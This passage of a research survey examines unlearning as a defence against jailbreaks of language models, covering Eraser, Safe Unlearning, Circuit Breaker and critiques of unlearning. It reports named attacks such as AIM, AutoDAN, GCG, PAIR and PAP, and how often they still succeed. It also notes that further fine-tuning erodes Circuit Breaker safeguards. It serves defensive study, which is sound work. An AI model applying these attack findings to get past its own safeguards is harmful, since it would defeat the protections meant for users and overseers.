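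These numbers make sense only if L_f is an average per token, but the formula Lu and colleagues print sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. For a 200-token answer averaging −1.2 per token, the sum would be −240, far below −2, and the forgetting term would switch off before training began. In their experiments, however, changing γ between 1 and 5 made a clear difference, and they report that plain gradient ascent stopped one attack completely as L_f neared −3. Sums over whole answers would be much larger in magnitude, so they almost certainly averaged over tokens.

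On that reading, γ = 2 requires fairly little forgetting. An average log-probability of −2 corresponds to a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, on the harmful answer. The model is no longer likely to reproduce the text, but it still gives each token a typical probability of more than one in eight. A higher γ made the model safer against the attack Lu and colleagues used for this test, which failed every time once γ reached 3, but general ability recovered fully only when γ was 1 or 2.

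### Results against four attacks

Lu and colleagues tested Eraser on Llama-2-7B-chat, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, with four attacks:

- AIM is a fixed role-play template that was popular among people who share jailbreaks.
- AutoDAN is an automated search that evolves a whole prompt for each question.
- GCG is an automated search that uses the model's gradients to find a string of text to add after the question.
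- PAP rewords the request persuasively. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each request, and only the most harmful of the five responses counted.

GPT-3.5-turbo rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a rating above 2 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rates on the AdvBench questions.

| Attack | Original model | Eraser |
|---|---|---|
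| AIM (template) | 19.61% | 0.57% |
| AutoDAN (search) | 24.61% | 2.88% |
| GCG (search) | 40.57% | 8.26% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 67.30% | 8.84% |

With the template, only three of the 520 questions still got a harmful answer. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 63.76%, compared with 63.59% before Eraser was applied, so these tests showed no damage to the model's general ability.

The persuasion result is the most impressive because Eraser blocked most of these attempts even though a persuasive rewording changes the question itself. In the other three attacks, the original question normally remains somewhere in the prompt, which is what the random prefixes and suffixes simulate.

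The April 2024 version already had the template and AutoDAN results, and the ablations and random-text control described below. The persuasion attack came later, since it uses GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released that July.

### Comparison with other defences

Lu and colleagues compared Eraser with several other defences. RSFT, a form of refusal training, collects the template, AutoDAN and GCG prompts that succeed against the original model and trains the model to refuse them. Eraser's training includes no real jailbreak prompts, so RSFT starts with an advantage against those three attacks. Lu and colleagues also applied Yao and colleagues' method to the same harmful answers. In the later version they added CAT, which searches for small changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt and trains the model to refuse despite them.

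Eraser's clearest advantage was on harmless questions about harmful subjects. Lu and colleagues wrote 150 such questions, for instance about the legal risks of a crime or how to dissuade someone from it. The original model refused 8.00% of them and Eraser 8.66%, a difference of about one question. Yao and colleagues' method refused 45.63% and RSFT 48.99%. When asked about the hazards of firearms, RSFT refused to answer, while Eraser listed them much as the original model did.

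The two methods also produced different replies to jailbreaks. When asked for help with insider trading through the jailbreak template, the model trained with Eraser refused, explained why and offered to discuss legal investments. The model trained with Yao and colleagues' method returned garbled text with a stray phrase about a serial killer. Eraser's reply is much better for a user, but a refusal does not show whether the model has forgotten anything about insider trading.

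Lu and colleagues also tested RA-LLM, a filter that deletes random parts of a prompt and checks whether the model then refuses. Unlike Eraser, it does not change the model's parameters. It cut the template's success rate on AdvBench to 6.92% and AutoDAN's to 5.96%, but Eraser cut both further. The filter also raised the average response time from 6.73 to 11.53 seconds, because each prompt needs 20 extra short responses. In a separate test, it refused 8% of harmless inputs.

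### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of Eraser matter, Lu and colleagues removed them one at a time. They ran these tests only with the template attack.

| Version | Template success | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.61% | 63.59% |
| Eraser | 0.57% | 63.76% |
| Without random prefixes and suffixes | 3.84% | 63.88% |
| Without entity questions (L_h) | 0.00% | 63.43% |
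| Without refusals (L_r) | 2.88% | 63.89% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.00% | 62.24% |

The random prefixes and suffixes help, but most of the protection remains without them. Distilling the refusals helps by a similar amount, so part of Eraser's defence comes from improved refusals. The entity questions make the model very slightly easier to jailbreak, as one would expect if they restore a little of what it had forgotten.

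The accuracy column is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues describe the model's general ability as severely impaired after gradient ascent alone, yet its accuracy is only 1.35 points below the original model's. The benchmarks mostly ask a model to choose among given answers, sometimes only two, so a model can score reasonably well and still write badly. Eraser's unchanged score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model can still converse as well as before.

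Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, later tested conversational ability directly with MT-Bench. When they applied Eraser to Llama-2-7B-chat, its score fell from 6.31 to 5.84, although its scores on the multiple-choice tests hardly changed. The score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer Meta model, fell from 8.10 to 7.86. Eraser therefore seems to make the models modestly worse at conversation.

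### The random-text control

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned text needs to be harmful. They replaced each harmful answer in the training data with a random sequence of tokens, which carries no knowledge, and ran gradient ascent on that. The template's success rate still fell from 19.61% to 5.38%. General accuracy fell to 61.65%, the lowest of any version they tested.

This result suggests that a low attack success rate is not a reliable sign of forgotten knowledge. Most of the jailbreaks stopped working even though the model had unlearned nothing about bombs or insider trading. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training made the model worse at everything, including harmful answers.

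They then ran the full Eraser procedure on the same random text. General accuracy recovered to 63.61%, and the template's success rate returned to 19.03%, close to its original level. When Eraser used real harmful answers, the model kept its general accuracy and the success rate fell to 0.57%. Lu and colleagues conclude that forgetting harmful text does contribute to the defence, while random text protected the model only by damaging it generally, and that protection disappeared once they repaired the damage.

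A simpler explanation for the 19.03% is that the forgetting term was zero from the first step. If the random tokens are drawn evenly from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, a model that has not seen the sequence cannot be expected to average a log-probability above ln(1/32,000), or about −10.4 per token. That is already far below the threshold of −2, so unless Lu and colleagues changed γ for this run, the model was trained only to imitate the original. It should then be about as easy to jailbreak as the original, and it was. Plain gradient ascent has no threshold, so it could keep lowering the probability of the random text and damaging the model.

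If this explanation is right, the control still shows that the two distillation losses provide almost no defence by themselves, so Eraser's protection must depend on gradient ascent against the harmful answers. But it does not show that the defence from unlearning random text disappears when general ability returns, because the model may not have unlearned any random text in that run.

Comparing the two runs of plain gradient ascent is more informative. Ascent on harmful answers stopped the template attack completely and left accuracy at 62.24%, while ascent on random text stopped fewer attacks and lowered accuracy further. This suggests that the content of the unlearned text matters. A better control would use fluent, harmless answers to the same harmful questions, because the model would assign them enough probability for the forgetting term to act on. If unlearning those answers also stopped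 jailbreaks, Eraser's success would come from disrupting the link between these questions and any answer, harmful or not.

These control runs used only the template, which failed against the original model four times in five. They don't show whether persuasion or an automated search would have worked against a model damaged by random text.

### Reworded questions and newer models

A more basic weakness of the main test is that its 520 AdvBench questions were also the training questions. Lu and colleagues therefore made a second set, AdvExtent, by reducing AdvBench to 139 harmful topics and writing three new requests for each, 417 in all. This tests new wording, but only on topics that Eraser saw in training. AutoDAN's success rate on AdvExtent fell from 44.36% to 5.99%. One of their tables shows the template's rate falling from 23.74% to 0.04%, but the second figure must be a misprint, because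 a single success in 417 would be 0.24%.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two sets when they repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-chat. Eraser cut the template's success rate from 3.27% to 0.77% on AdvBench, but only from 10.79% to 8.15% on AdvExtent, where RSFT cut it to 0.48%. The pattern was similar on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Eraser cut the AdvExtent rate from 9.83% to 6.95%. If Eraser had removed the knowledge behind the answers, rewording the request should have made little difference.

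Against a mix of jailbreaks from six methods, Eraser reduced the success rate from 21.15% to 14.76% on Llama-2, but only from 16.43% to 15.90% on Llama-3. Wang and colleagues also found more over-refusal than Lu and colleagues had. On a standard test of harmless prompts that look harmful, Eraser raised the refusal rate from 28.80% to 33.33% on Llama-2 and from 3.20% to 5.22% on Llama-3.

Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and methods often do worse in rivals' comparisons than in their inventors' own tests. The two papers also report different success rates without a defence, 19.61% in one and 3.27% in the other, even though they used the same template, questions and model. Differences in how the two groups generated and judged responses could explain the gap. A language model acting as judge can mistake a vague or false answer for a harmful one, and the success rate depends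 on where the researchers set the cut-off. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

Wang and colleagues also estimated which parameters of an Eraser-trained model mattered most when it received plain harmful questions and which mattered most during successful jailbreaks. The two groups overlapped very little in the middle layers. The researchers infer that jailbreaks elicit harmful answers through parameters that the unlearning did not change. The evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the weak results on reworded requests.

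In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested Eraser and SKU on four newer small models. They adapted the methods so that the model also trained on medical questions and answers. For the attacks, they combined harmful questions with 20 jailbreak prompts not used in training. The table shows attack success rates on one of their two jailbreak sets, and the other gave similar results.

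| Model | Original | Medical training only | Eraser | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 48.6% | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% | 60.3% | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.2% | 39.2% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2% | 45.9% | 45.1% | 7.0% |

Medical training alone made three of the four models easier to jailbreak. Eraser offset this very well on Llama-3.2-3B but hardly at all on OLMo-2-7B. Eraser did stop the OLMo model from giving any harmful answers when Sasaki and colleagues asked one set of harmful questions directly, but disguised questions still worked almost half the time. This is the problem Lu and colleagues had set out to solve.

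SKU was steadier, which partly answers the question that Liu, Dou and colleagues had left open. But its models scored at most about half as well as the medically trained ones at summarising patients' questions.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Eraser defends only against the harmful subjects in its training data, and that nobody can list every such subject. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) examines whether forgetting can spread to harms outside the list. Sasaki and colleagues avoid needing a list by training the model to forget everything except medicine. This cut jailbreak success to 0.3% or less on all four models, but it is an option only for an assistant that never has to answer questions outside its specialty.

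## Safe Unlearning and the spread of forgetting to unseen harms

In July 2024, three months after Eraser appeared, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Safe Unlearning* that an unlearning defence may not need a complete list of harmful subjects. After they trained a model to unlearn its answers to a few harmful questions, it also stopped answering most others, even when a jailbreak disguised them.

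Zhang, Yang and colleagues think harmful answers are a better target for a jailbreak defence than harmful questions. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful questions, so a question worded in a new way can get past it. An attacker can ask how to make a bomb through a role-play, through a pretended "developer mode", or in fragments that the model has to join up. These prompts have little in common, but the harmful answers resemble one another because they all describe how to make a bomb.

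Training lowers the probability of the harmful answer after the plain question. This does not guarantee a lower probability after a disguised version of the question, because the probability a language model gives an answer depends on the prompt. Only an experiment can show whether the probability falls there too.

The best-known experiment in the paper's first version trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, on just 20 harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts. Harmful answers to new harmful questions wrapped in jailbreaks fell from 82.6% to 7.7%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose safety training used about 100,000 examples, still gave harmful answers to 21.9%, even with an added instruction to be safe.

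By May 2025 the researchers had revised the paper and retitled it *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. The revision presents the spread of forgetting, which it calls the *ripple effect*, as its contribution, and Safe Unlearning as one of several methods that produce it. For example, a model that unlearns the steps of a theft may also unlearn how to make a bomb.

### A forget term that fades

Safe Unlearning minimises a weighted sum of three losses, with constants *a* and *b* as the weights:

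$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + a\,L_{\text{refuse}} + b\,L_{\text{forget}}$$

The retain loss is ordinary training on helpful answers to harmless questions. The refusal loss is ordinary training on refusals of the harmful questions. The forget loss comes from negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is itself a cut-down form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on people's preferences. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

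$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y_w)}{P_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{P(y_l)}{P_0(y_l)}\right)$$

P is an answer's probability in the model under training, P₀ is its probability in the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues obtained NPO by deleting the preferred answer, which leaves

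$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{P(y_l)}{P_0(y_l)}\right) = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{P(y_l)}{P_0(y_l)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Safe Unlearning uses a rescaled NPO loss, which is bounded and pushes down the probability of a harmful answer less strongly as that answer becomes less likely. The weight on this push is β/2 times the original NPO weight, so with β = 1 it starts at 0.5 instead of 1. It falls to about 0.09 once the harmful answer is ten times less likely than at the start, and to about 0.01 once it is a hundred times less likely. By then the retain and refusal losses have most of the influence on training.

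The value of β matters a great deal because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 200-token answer becomes a hundred times less likely when each token becomes only about 2% less likely. With β = 0.1, the weight shrinks a hundredfold only after the answer has become 10²⁰ times less likely, or each token about 21% less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stops shrinking and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

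The other two losses are also necessary. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues left out the refusal loss, their models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition. Leaving out the retain loss cut Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 3.23, while its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 67.4% to 66.3%.

### DPO and Circuit Breaker as unlearning

The 2024 version distinguished DPO from unlearning. DPO rewards a wide gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, and training can widen the gap without making the harmful answer very unlikely. The researchers found that DPO often lowered the probability of both, so the model responded to jailbreaks with nonsense.

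The revised paper counts DPO with a small β as an unlearning method, and the DPO formula suggests why this is reasonable. When β is small, the gap in log-probability between the refusal and the harmful answer has to become very large before training eases off. The refusal can add only a little to this gap because its probability can't rise above one, so most of the gap has to come from the harmful answer becoming less likely. The first version's results fit this account. On one set of new harmful questions, DPO raised the perplexity of harmful answers on Vicuna-7B from 3.4 to about 1,300, whereas refusal fine-tuning raised it only to 3.8.

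The other method they count is Circuit Breaker, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had proposed a month before Safe Unlearning. Circuit Breaker grew out of RMU and also works on activations, but it needs no random target. Its main loss is the cosine similarity between a harmful text's activation in the original model and in the model under training, with negative values counted as zero:

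$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

Suppose the original activation is (1, −1). Before training, the new activation is the same and the loss is 1. If training turns the new activation to (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the original, the loss falls to zero and no longer changes the activation. A second loss penalises any change in the activations for harmless text. Training starts with only the first loss and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are weighted equally.

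Zou and colleagues also target harmful answers. For models that already refuse, they delete the harmful request from each training example and keep only the harmful reply, so the training doesn't depend on how someone asked. Across ten test settings, nine of them attacks, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model. MT-Bench scores hardly changed.

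Circuit Breaker is presented as an alternative to refusal training that aims to remove the model's ability to produce harmful output. That aim is close enough to unlearning that it is fair to call the method unlearning. But its responses look quite different to a user from those of Safe Unlearning. In the examples that Zhang, Yang and colleagues print, Circuit Breaker often answers a jailbreak with strings of broken words, while Safe Unlearning usually gives a fluent refusal.

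Under this classification, "unlearning" covers any training that makes harmful answers very improbable, whether or not high perplexity shows the knowledge is gone. The claim of a ripple effect is about this broad group of methods.

### Results on unseen questions

The main experiments in the first version used 100 training questions from AdvBench. For each one, a public model without safety training wrote 20 harmful answers, and the researchers kept the five that overlapped least in wording. The table shows Vicuna-7B's results on 100 new harmful questions, each asked plainly and with 20 different jailbreak prompts. The fourth column is the share of questions that got a harmful answer in at least one of these 21 forms. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

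| Training | Plain questions | Jailbroken questions | Any of 21 prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 82.6% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 1.0% | 68.6% | 100% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 0% | 11.9% | 87.0% | 37.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a threshold | 0% | 6.1% | 55.0% | 32.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 4.4% | 45.0% | 24.0% |

Refusal fine-tuning here is Safe Unlearning without the forget loss. It handled nearly all the plain questions but few of the disguised ones, as expected from the argument about questions and answers. Adding any of the three forget terms improved the results greatly.

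The choice of forget term seems to matter less. Gradient ascent with a threshold, an idea similar to Eraser's, did almost as well as Safe Unlearning. The automatic judge is about 93% accurate on a similar test, so the gap between 6.1% and 4.4% means little.

The fourth column is less encouraging, because a real attacker can try more than one prompt. An attacker who tried all 21 would still have got a harmful answer to 45% of the questions, and to 70% when the researchers used a Mistral model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that many of these replies express agreement without describing any harmful action, so the true figures may be considerably lower.

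The revised paper switched to HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, using 100 questions for training and 100 others for testing. The retain set was 1,000 harmless dialogues. The two main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The revision also used stronger attacks, including PAIR, GPTFuzzer and DRA. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds. GPTFuzzer automatically varies jailbreak templates written by people, and DRA disguises the request so that the model has to reconstruct it. The table gives attack success rates for the Llama model.

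| Attack | No defence | Refusal fine-tuning | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 91% | 78% | 1% |
| GCG | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| PAIR | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| GPTFuzzer | 39% | 48% | 1% |
| DRA | 75% | 81% | 7% |

The first column probably exaggerates the benefit. The "no defence" model is a copy of Meta's released model that the researchers had further trained on harmless dialogues. This makes the comparison between columns fair, but harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as the medical training in Sasaki and colleagues' experiment did. Zou and colleagues attacked the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly older model, and measured only 3.7% for AutoDAN, 44.5% for GCG and 18.7% for PAIR. Their set-up differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who starts from a released model should expect a smaller improvement than 91% to 1%. Safe Unlearning's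 advantage over refusal fine-tuning is more certain.

The result also held on three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Forcing the reply to open with compliant words worked on 75% to 90% of the unseen questions without a defence, and on 76% to 91% after refusal fine-tuning. After Safe Unlearning it never worked, though GCG still succeeded on 1% to 5% of questions. Conversational ability fell slightly on the smallest model and rose slightly on the other two.

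Wang and colleagues got more mixed results when they tested Safe Unlearning on models with stronger refusals. It handled reworded requests much better than Eraser had. The role-play template succeeded on only 0.72% of the AdvExtent questions, on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their broad mix of jailbreaks from six methods was harder:

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
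|---|---|---|
| None | 21.15% | 16.43% |
| Refusal fine-tuning on successful jailbreaks | 15.20% | 15.10% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% |
| Circuit Breaker | 11.15% | 14.80% |

On Llama-3, no method in this table made much difference, and Safe Unlearning did slightly worse than refusal fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' method did better but still left 12.20%. These results make it doubtful that unlearning a few answers gives general protection to a model that already refuses most harmful requests. The jailbreaks that still work on such a model may be the hardest to stop by unlearning.

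### Why forgetting might spread

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers. As part of their evidence, they recorded a model's last-layer activation at the end of each text and plotted the texts as points using t-SNE, which reduces thousands of numbers to two. Plain harmful questions formed a cluster, which would explain why refusal training carries over from one plain question to another. The same questions inside jailbreaks appeared elsewhere on the plot. Harmful answers on different subjects formed their own cluster, away from the harmless answers. If the model represents harmful answers similarly, training it not to give some of them should also make it less likely to give the rest.

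These maps are weak evidence. t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters, and the harmless answers in the plot were replies to harmless questions, so the clusters may reflect subject matter as much as harmfulness. Harmless answers about theft and explosives would have made a better comparison.

Zou and colleagues provide better evidence that harmful answers have something in common inside a model. They left the model unchanged, trained a small classifier to recognise harmful replies from the activations, and cut off any reply it flagged. This reduced average attack success on their Mistral model from 80.6% to 14.3%, close to the 11.2% that Circuit Breaker achieved in the same tests. Because one classifier could recognise harmful replies under attacks it had not trained on, the activations must contain some general sign of harm. But this result also suggests that the ripple effect may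 not require forgetting. Safe Unlearning may teach a model to detect that it is producing something harmful and stop, which would prevent harmful answers about bombs even if the model had forgotten nothing about them.

Different crimes also share steps. A plan to steal from a charity and a plan to get a bomb past airport security may both involve a false identity document. Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined a harmful answer to the airport question, which was not in the training data, and found that after unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B gave very low probabilities to almost all of its specific harmful steps. The false document had appeared in the training answers, but other steps had not, so shared steps can't be the whole explanation.

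Harmful answers also tend to open in the same way, with phrases such as "Here are a few methods". On Vicuna-7B, the probability of one word in such an opening fell from 0.42 to about one in 100 billion when the question was how to destroy a friend's phone and blame someone else. In a reply about unusual Christmas traditions, the corresponding probability fell only from 0.950 to 0.934. The model had stopped using the phrase after harmful questions but kept it for harmless ones. To do this, it has to tell the two kinds of question apart, as refusal training also requires.

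The openings don't fully explain this either, because Safe Unlearning blocked every forced-opening attack on the Qwen models, even though those attacks supplied the first words of a compliant reply.

Some of the apparent spread may reflect writing style. In the first version, the same uncensored model wrote both the harmful answers used in training and the answers to new questions on which the researchers measured perplexity. A model that had only learned to avoid the uncensored model's phrasing would also show high perplexity on the new answers. The attack success rates don't have this problem, because they are based on replies the attacked model writes itself.

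To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one similarity at a time, for instance by training on answers that share steps with the test answers but not their openings. Zou and colleagues partly did this with Circuit Breaker. They divided their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Protection was strong within the training category. In other categories, it depended largely on how close they were to the training data, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities gave wider protection than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

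This supports the general idea that forgetting spreads to similar material, and it also limits the title's claim. The 100 HarmBench test questions were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training questions, so most of them probably belonged to familiar kinds of harm.

### Harms that the forgetting did not reach

PAIR was the most successful attack on Safe Unlearning, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined the requests for which it worked. A typical one asked for a persuasive article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated for political reasons. Two harmful answers they sampled for this request used different arguments, whereas two answers about making a bomb shared materials and steps. When harmful answers vary this much, unlearning a few examples leaves the model many other ways to write the article.

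They looked for further gaps with AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They took 15 questions from each of its 16 risk categories and ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B after it had unlearned the HarmBench answers. Many failures involved harms implicit in a request. For instance, sorting people's profiles by nationality can produce a biased result, even though it requires no dangerous knowledge. Most failures in the categories for discrimination, hate and harm to children were of this kind.

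In other failures, the harm depended on context or on the developer's policy. Instructions for building a chemical sprayer could help a gardener or an attacker, and policies might differ on whether to allow a dating script for young adults. These cases were common in the categories for privacy, sexual content, and violence and extremism.

With 15 questions per category, a single answer changes a category's rate by almost seven percentage points, and the researchers grouped the failures after seeing them. But the pattern follows from their explanation. If forgetting spreads because harmful answers share content, it should stop where they share none. These failures are arguably better support for the explanation than the t-SNE maps. The abstract of the version NeurIPS listed in 2025 accordingly refers to the "generalization boundary" of the ripple effect, where an earlier abstract mentioned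 only potential limitations.

### Spread to harmless questions

After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 29.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 4.0%. On a set of 250 prompts, refusals rose from 10 to 74, which is a serious drawback for a general-purpose assistant.

The over-refusal seems to come mostly from the refusal loss rather than the forget loss. In the first version, refusal fine-tuning alone made Vicuna-7B refuse 30.0% of these prompts, and adding the forget loss reduced the figure to 24.0%. On the Mistral model, it fell from 26.4% to 19.6%. But without the refusal loss, the model responds to harmful questions with gibberish. Circuit Breaker's effect on over-refusal is hard to judge from XSTest, because Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their retain set. On real user conversations from another source, Circuit Breaker raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from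 2.2% to 6.2%.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also checked whether their models had lost harmless knowledge close to what they unlearned. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o harmful questions with their answers and had it write 100 harmless questions that draw on similar knowledge. After unlearning, the Llama model still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of these questions, and the Mistral model to 99%.

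These questions were fairly easy. One asked for legal uses of a VPN, a tool for private browsing, while the harmful original was about downloading pirated files without getting caught. Another asked how a city's water supply works, while the original was about contaminating it. A model could lose much of its knowledge of chemistry or microbiology and still answer both. Zhang, Yang and colleagues leave a systematic study to future work.

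The 97% and the 29.6% are compatible because the 100 questions sounded harmless, while the XSTest prompts were written to sound harmful. Together they suggest that whether the model answers a question now depends more on how the question sounds than on the knowledge the answer requires.

Other researchers call this kind of unwanted spread a "ripple effect". Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define it as the average loss of accuracy at each distance from the unlearned topic. For topics in the WMDP biology questions, they ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity and generated multiple-choice questions from each article. For the influenza B virus, the first ten or so articles are mostly about other influenza viruses. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear between ranks 250 and 500, and most articles after that are unrelated.

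They then tested eight unlearning methods that other researchers had applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all eight resulting models lost accuracy on topics increasingly far from the target. These methods removed knowledge of dual-use biology, whereas Safe Unlearning removes answers to harmful requests, so its losses could be smaller. But if forgetting spreads from theft to bomb-making because of a similarity between them, it could just as well spread to bank security, and 100 easy questions would be unlikely to detect that.

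Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such losses automatically. They used reinforcement learning to train a question-writing model, which earned its highest reward when the unlearned model produced gibberish. In the worst case, 98.7% of their test questions got irrelevant or nonsensical replies from an unlearned model, although the original model could answer them. Because the search was designed to find failures, this figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use, but it does show that large gaps can exist where standard benchmarks find none.

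## The case that unlearning cannot deliver what is asked of it

Safe Unlearning and its rivals still fail against some attacks and damage some harmless knowledge. Better methods might reduce both problems, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, argues that people ask unlearning for things it could not provide even if every method worked as designed. The paper came out in December 2024, and a shorter version appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025. Its 37 authors work in computer science, law and policy, and two of them helped to develop SISA, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

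### A model is not a database

A company can delete a customer from a database by finding the customer's entry and erasing it, but a trained model has no such entry. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers can search and edit a training set much like a database, but this only helps before training.

Cooper and colleagues also separate information in the training data from information a model can derive from it. If the training text contains Susan's phone number, the number is *observed information*. If the text also mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia and that Carlos is going to her house on Thursday, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though this appears nowhere in the text. They call this *latent information*. They use the term *higher-order concepts* for things such as Spiderman, toxicity or an artistic style, which combine a great deal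 of both.

Retraining and SISA work only on observed information, because the developer has to list the examples to leave out. Nobody can list every example that bears on a concept such as how to make a toxic molecule.

The claim that a model has no entries to delete is partly empirical. Researchers may get better at locating facts inside models, which would weaken the claim. But locating facts would not help remove latent information, because the model may hold no record of a conclusion until a prompt leads it to draw it.

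### Suppression does not replace removal

Cooper and colleagues describe five mismatches between the aims and methods of unlearning. One, which is true by definition, is that suppressing an output does not show whether the information is still in the parameters.

Whether the difference between removing data and suppressing it matters depends on the purpose. If a law required a company to remove particular data from a model, making the model less likely to repeat it would probably not be enough. But sometimes suppression is enough. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

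The difference between suppressed and absent knowledge matters for safety if suppressed knowledge can come back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. They also applied Circuit Breaker to a model trained on the unfiltered data. When they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, Circuit Breaker's protection quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. A developer who adapted the Circuit Breaker model for a harmless purpose could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

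### Removal does not guarantee suppression

Cooper and colleagues argue that a model can produce something resembling the deleted data even after a developer retrains it from scratch without that data. In their simplest example, a model that has never seen Susan's phone number may still happen to generate it because it has seen many other phone numbers.

This example is a weak objection to unlearning. A language model gives some probability to every possible token, so no amount of training can make a string of digits impossible. But a model that picked seven digits at random would print Susan's number only about once in ten million tries, and nobody reading it would learn that it was hers. Privacy depends on whether the model is more likely to give that number than any other when someone asks for Susan's, and researchers can measure that.

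CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Its training set had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did have personal photographs in which he appears, such as those from visits to Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas produced pictures that a court might consider substantially similar to Disney's character.

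This shows that leaving out the unlicensed pictures doesn't leave out Mickey Mouse, since he also appeared in the photographs. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman. A developer who removes only the copyrighted images keeps photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would probably get rid of Spiderman, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.

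Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain why retraining can leave knowledge in place. They use a memorisation score from earlier work, which compares models trained with and without an example x whose correct label is y:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[f_{\text{with }x}(x) = y] - \Pr[f_{\text{without }x}(x) = y]$$

Suppose models trained on a photograph of a cat label it correctly 96% of the time, and models trained without it do so 94% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.02, so retraining without the photograph changes almost nothing, because models can learn to recognise the cat from other cat photographs. If the photograph had been mislabelled as a chair, only models trained on it would repeat the mistake, so the score would be high and retraining without it would remove the error.

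Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for making a model match one that never trained on any example of a concept. *Position* recommends nearly the reverse, using "unlearning" only for the removal of a specified dataset. But both papers hold that deleting some examples of a skill need not delete the skill, because models generalise.

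### How often deleted text comes back

We can't work out from first principles how often this happens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured it for exact wording in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. All seven authors also co-wrote the paper by Cooper and colleagues.

The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete 151,598 of them. The researchers then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete about 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could still complete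 about 1%.

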